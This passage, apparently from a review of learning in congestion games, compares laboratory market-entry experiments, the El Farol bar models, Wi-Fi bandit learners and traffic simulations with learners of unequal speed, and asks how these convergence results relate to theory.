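Duffy and Hopkins prove that two kinds of learner sort themselves in this way. The first knows only its own payoffs and chooses each action with probability proportional to the total that the action has earned. On average, its choice probabilities follow the replicator equation, with steps that shrink as the totals grow, and play converges to a pure equilibrium with probability 1. The second also credits an action with what it would have earned in rounds when the player didn't take it. Play then converges to a point near a pure equilibrium, provided that players respond sharply enough to differences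 in payoff.

They then ran nine sessions of 100 rounds with 54 students, three sessions for each kind of feedback. In the limited condition, students saw only their own payoffs and didn't know they were playing a game. In the aggregate condition, they knew the payoff formula and saw how many players had entered. In the full condition, they also saw who had entered. The table covers the last ten rounds. The sorting index is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all six players enter equally often and 0.667 if two players make all the entries.

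| Feedback | Average entrants in the three groups | Average sorting index | Groups at a pure equilibrium throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.1, 1.9, 2.3 | 0.616 | 0 |
| Aggregate | 2.1, 2.3, 3.0 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Full | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.650 | 2 |

The students with bandit feedback moved towards sorting, as the theorem predicts, but only near the end. Those who knew the payoff formula and the number of entrants did no better, and one of their groups still had three entrants on average. Only students who could see each other's choices reached a pure equilibrium and stayed there, one group from round 54 and another from round 85. Neither kind of learner in the theorems uses the other players' identities, so the theory predicts that this information will have no effect.

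When players can see who enters, they can build a reputation, and a player who notices that two others always enter can give up. In one of the groups with full feedback, three players competed for the two places, and in rounds 31 to 40 they averaged \$6.20 each, \$1.80 less than they would have earned outside. One of them eventually gave up. The other two then earned 20 cents a round more than they would have by staying out, so in the 60 remaining rounds they could recover at most \$12 of the \$18 each had given up. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case of this behaviour. No group took turns as the only entrant, although doing so would have raised the average payoff from \$8.07 to \$8.37.

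Two calculations from Duffy and Hopkins's equations suggest that the theorems don't explain the sorting that occurred. For learners who know only their own payoffs, a small difference between two players near the mixed equilibrium grows roughly as $n^{0.04}$ over $n$ rounds, so it doubles only when the number of rounds increases ten-million-fold. They report that simulated learners moved markedly towards equilibrium within 100 rounds, but early luck must account for much of that. If both actions start with a total of 1 and the first one tried earns 8, the learner has a 90% chance of choosing it again in the next round.

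Learners who also consider the payoffs they missed sort only if they respond strongly enough to payoffs. In this game, their log-odds of entering must rise by more than 2 for each extra dollar that entering would have earned on average. Below that, the equations have a single resting point, at which everybody enters equally often. Duffy and Hopkins estimate responses of about 0.24 in the aggregate condition and 0.64 in the full condition. These estimates may be too low, because they exclude the players who almost always entered or almost always stayed out. Even so, the students seem to have sorted more because of persistent personal tendencies than because of their responses to payoffs.

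The same estimates support one part of the theory, that people use the feedback they get in the way the models assume. With bandit feedback, students responded to what entering had earned them. With more information, they responded to what they would have earned by entering, and their own past earnings had no detectable effect.

Earlier experiments had made sorting harder. According to Duffy and Hopkins, they either kept the capacity fixed but lasted only about 20 rounds, or changed it during play, which also changes how many players should enter. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* used several capacities in random order and found large individual differences that did not diminish with practice.

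### The El Farol bar

A famous version of the market-entry game comes from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994). Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They all know the past attendance but can't talk to each other beforehand. No forecast can be right if everyone uses it. For example, if all 100 expected last week's attendance to repeat, they would all go one week and all stay at home the next, like the two players who jump between routes A and B.

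Arthur gave each simulated person a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60, and regular cycles disappeared because people whose rules detected a cycle removed it by acting on it. About 40 per cent of the forecasts in use were above 60 and 60 per cent were below, but the particular forecasts in each group kept changing. Attendance looks random, although the program is deterministic once the rules have been handed out. Zambrano explains this by representing Arthur's model as a game whose equilibria are all completely mixed, and showing that the distribution of attendance becomes similar to the one in those equilibria.

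Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, replaced the forecasters with reinforcement learners that know only their own payoffs, on the argument that people who stay at home usually don't find out what the bar was like that evening. An evening in an uncrowded bar is worth $G$, staying at home $S$ and an evening in a crowded bar $B$, with $G>S>B>0$. If the bar has room for exactly $C$ of $N$ people, every choice of which $C$ people go is a pure equilibrium. With 100 people and 60 places, there are about $1.4\times10^{28}$ of these equilibria.

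Whitehead proves that play converges to a pure equilibrium with probability 1. Like the proof by Heliou and colleagues, Whitehead's combines stochastic approximation with the potential. But here each person's step depends on their own total payoff so far, so Whitehead adds an equation for every person's step. Whitehead then rules out the mixed equilibria by showing that they are unstable.

Duffy and Hopkins had proved the same for payoffs that decline steadily with the number of entrants. Whitehead's result covers a payoff that drops suddenly when the bar fills up. Intuitively, occasional visitors are disappointed more often than regulars, so they come less and less, which makes the regulars' evenings better.

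Both models therefore predict an average attendance close to 60, but in Arthur's model the crowd keeps changing, while in Whitehead's the same 60 people always go. Distinguishing them requires records of each person's choices. In those records, the drivers studied by Selten and colleagues look more like Arthur's crowd. The two best-sorted groups in Duffy and Hopkins's experiment look like Whitehead's, although they had much more information than Whitehead's learners do.

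### Wi-Fi networks that learn selfishly

Neighbouring Wi-Fi networks often interfere with each other and have no common owner to coordinate them. Wilhelmi, Cano and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative Spatial Reuse in Wireless Networks via Selfish Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated two to eight networks in one small space. Each network had 12 actions, each combining one of three channels with one of four power levels. It observed only its own throughput, as a fraction of what it would have had alone.

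This is not quite a congestion game, because how much a network's performance drops depends on which neighbours share its channel, how close they are and how much power they use, not just on how many there are. Rosenthal's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium, and the paper doesn't claim that one exists.

The networks used one of four rules: epsilon-greedy with a decaying exploration rate, EXP3 with a decaying step, UCB, or Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler keeps a bell curve of plausible values for each action's average reward, draws one value from each curve, and takes the action with the highest draw. The curves narrow as the sampler observes more rewards.

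In the first test, four networks stood in a symmetric grid, so two of them had to share a channel. Over 10,000 rounds, all four learning rules came close to the fairest allocation on average. But with epsilon-greedy, EXP3 and UCB, the networks kept changing channels, so their throughput rose and fell. According to the paper, such swings can disrupt the protocols that carry internet traffic. With Thompson sampling, each network came to prefer one action, and throughput varied much less.

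The paper describes some of this behaviour as collaborative, because in the fairest allocation, networks that share a channel moderate their power. This is open to doubt, because under the paper's own throughput formula, more power always raises a network's throughput, whatever the others do, so a selfish network never gains by turning its power down. The good averages probably come mostly from how the networks spread across channels. If two networks sharing a channel both raise their power by the same factor, the ratio of signal to interference hardly changes, so selfish power choices may do little harm here.

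When networks were placed at random, all the rules beat a static configuration with two or four networks, but EXP3 did worse than the static configuration with six or eight. Wilhelmi and colleagues attribute the differences between the rules to the fact that UCB and Thompson sampling use the distribution of rewards, not only their size. For EXP3, the step size may be a simpler explanation. They set it to $0.1/\sqrt t$ after tests on the four-network grid, where larger values gave about the same average throughput. With this step size, an action that had always given a reward 0.1 higher than another would be only about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen after 10,000 rounds. With the fixed step derived from the regret bound for 12 actions and 10,000 rounds, it would be about 600 times as likely.

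Wilhelmi and colleagues also had the networks take turns choosing while the others kept their actions fixed, so each network measured its action over several rounds before choosing again. This resembles the process in Rosenthal's proof. It made throughput much steadier for epsilon-greedy, EXP3 and UCB, but slightly lowered the average because bad choices lasted longer. It did not help Thompson sampling when the networks were placed randomly. Taking turns requires some signal to keep the networks in order, so they are no longer strictly independent.

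*Potential and Pitfalls of Multi-Armed Bandits for Decentralized Spatial Reuse in WLANs* (Wilhelmi, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) made the model more realistic by including the rule that Wi-Fi devices listen before they transmit. It compared selfish Thompson samplers with a version in which neighbouring networks learn from a shared reward. In simulations, both improved throughput and fairness over a fixed default configuration.

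### Fast and slow learners

Real commuters don't all adapt at the same speed. Michailidis and colleagues simulated 200 epsilon-greedy Q-learners travelling to the same destination, half from one starting place and half from another. Each learner saw only its own travel costs, and all used the same exploration rate, which decayed over time. The average step size was 0.2, but one group's could be up to five times the other's (about 0.33 and 0.07).

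Their first network is a version of the Braess network with two starting points. As on the original network, the free link raises the equilibrium cost of a trip from 1.5 to 2. When both groups had the same step size, the cost after the link opened ended up between these values, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When the step sizes differed, the faster-learning group had shorter trips and kept this advantage to the end of the 10,000 rounds. The average cost for the whole population was about the same in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

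The second network is a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro, with travellers from the west and the east of the city heading for Central Station. It has three phases: before the North–South line opened in 2018, with that line, and with a possible future link between the west and Amstel station.

| Phase | Total cost at equilibrium | Gap in average cost between west and east at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
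| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.8 |
| With the west–Amstel link | 6,648 | 4.5 |

In all three phases the equilibrium also has the lowest total cost, and each extension narrows the gap. When every learner had the same step size, total cost eventually fell to its equilibrium level. With very unequal step sizes, total cost still reached that level in the first two phases, but only after thousands of rounds. In the second phase, when travellers from the east learned faster, those from the west had longer trips than at equilibrium. In the third phase, for some ratios of step sizes, total cost never fell to its equilibrium level. A price of anarchy of 1 therefore did not guarantee that these learners would share the benefits of a new line as they would at equilibrium.

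The paper doesn't isolate why faster learners do better, but decaying exploration is a likely reason. Each learner starts with random estimates. After ten trips on a route, the initial guess still makes up about half of the estimate for a learner with a step of 0.07, but less than 2 per cent for one with a step of 0.33. Once exploration stops, the slow learner is more likely to stick with a bad route because of a bad first guess.

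In the single-source Braess simulations of Carissimo and colleagues, by contrast, a slow learner did best among fast ones. The learners never stopped exploring, so the costs kept cycling. Only one of the hundred learners used a different step size, while Michailidis and colleagues changed it for half the population. Whether fast learning helps seems to depend on whether conditions are still changing and on how many others learn fast.

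Michailidis and colleagues treat the step size as a stand-in for wealth, citing evidence that richer people explore more and tolerate more risk. But exploration and step size are different parameters, and their simulations keep exploration equal across groups. The results show that unequal learning speeds can produce unequal travel times, but not that richer commuters have larger step sizes.

### Which comparisons are fair

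| Setting | Players | Rounds | Feedback | Did individual choices settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads, students | 18 | 200 | own road, or both roads | no |
| Market entry, students | 6 | 100 | own payoff, number of entrants, or everyone's choices | in 2 of 9 groups |
| El Farol, forecasters | 100 | 100 | all past attendance figures | no |
| Wi-Fi, four learning rules | 2 to 8 | 10,000 | own throughput | partly, with Thompson sampling |

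The two-road experiment is the cleanest test of feedback. Its two conditions differ in a single piece of information, and six groups played under each. In the market-entry game, moving from limited to aggregate feedback changes several things at once, since the students also learn the payoff formula and that there are other players. Moving from aggregate to full feedback changes only one thing, but just three groups played under each condition. With so few groups, a one-sided rank test reaches the 5 per cent level only if every group in one condition ranks above every group in the other.

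A smaller group doesn't seem to be enough for play to settle. The groups of six that stayed at a pure equilibrium could see exactly who had entered the market, and the drivers, who played in groups of 18, had no such information. A fairer comparison is between the drivers who saw both travel times and the market-entry groups who saw only the number of entrants, and neither settled. The incentives also differ. At equilibrium, a driver who moves alone loses 2 or 3 of a payoff of 10, while an entrant who leaves the market loses only 20 cents of \$8.20.

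Arthur's and Whitehead's models use the same game but differ in feedback and learning rule. Whitehead notes that the sorting result also holds for people who learn the attendance even when they stay at home, which suggests that the learning rule matters more than the feedback.

Step size is the hardest quantity to compare with theory. Experimenters can't set it for a person, and the laboratory studies don't estimate it in a form comparable with the stability threshold for large populations. In that theory, only the product of step size and demand matters, so a test would have to vary the number of players and their step sizes separately. Wilhelmi and colleagues varied the number of networks and kept the rules the same, but the networks shared the same space and three channels, so interference grew with their number. Michailidis and colleagues varied the step sizes but always had 200 travellers.
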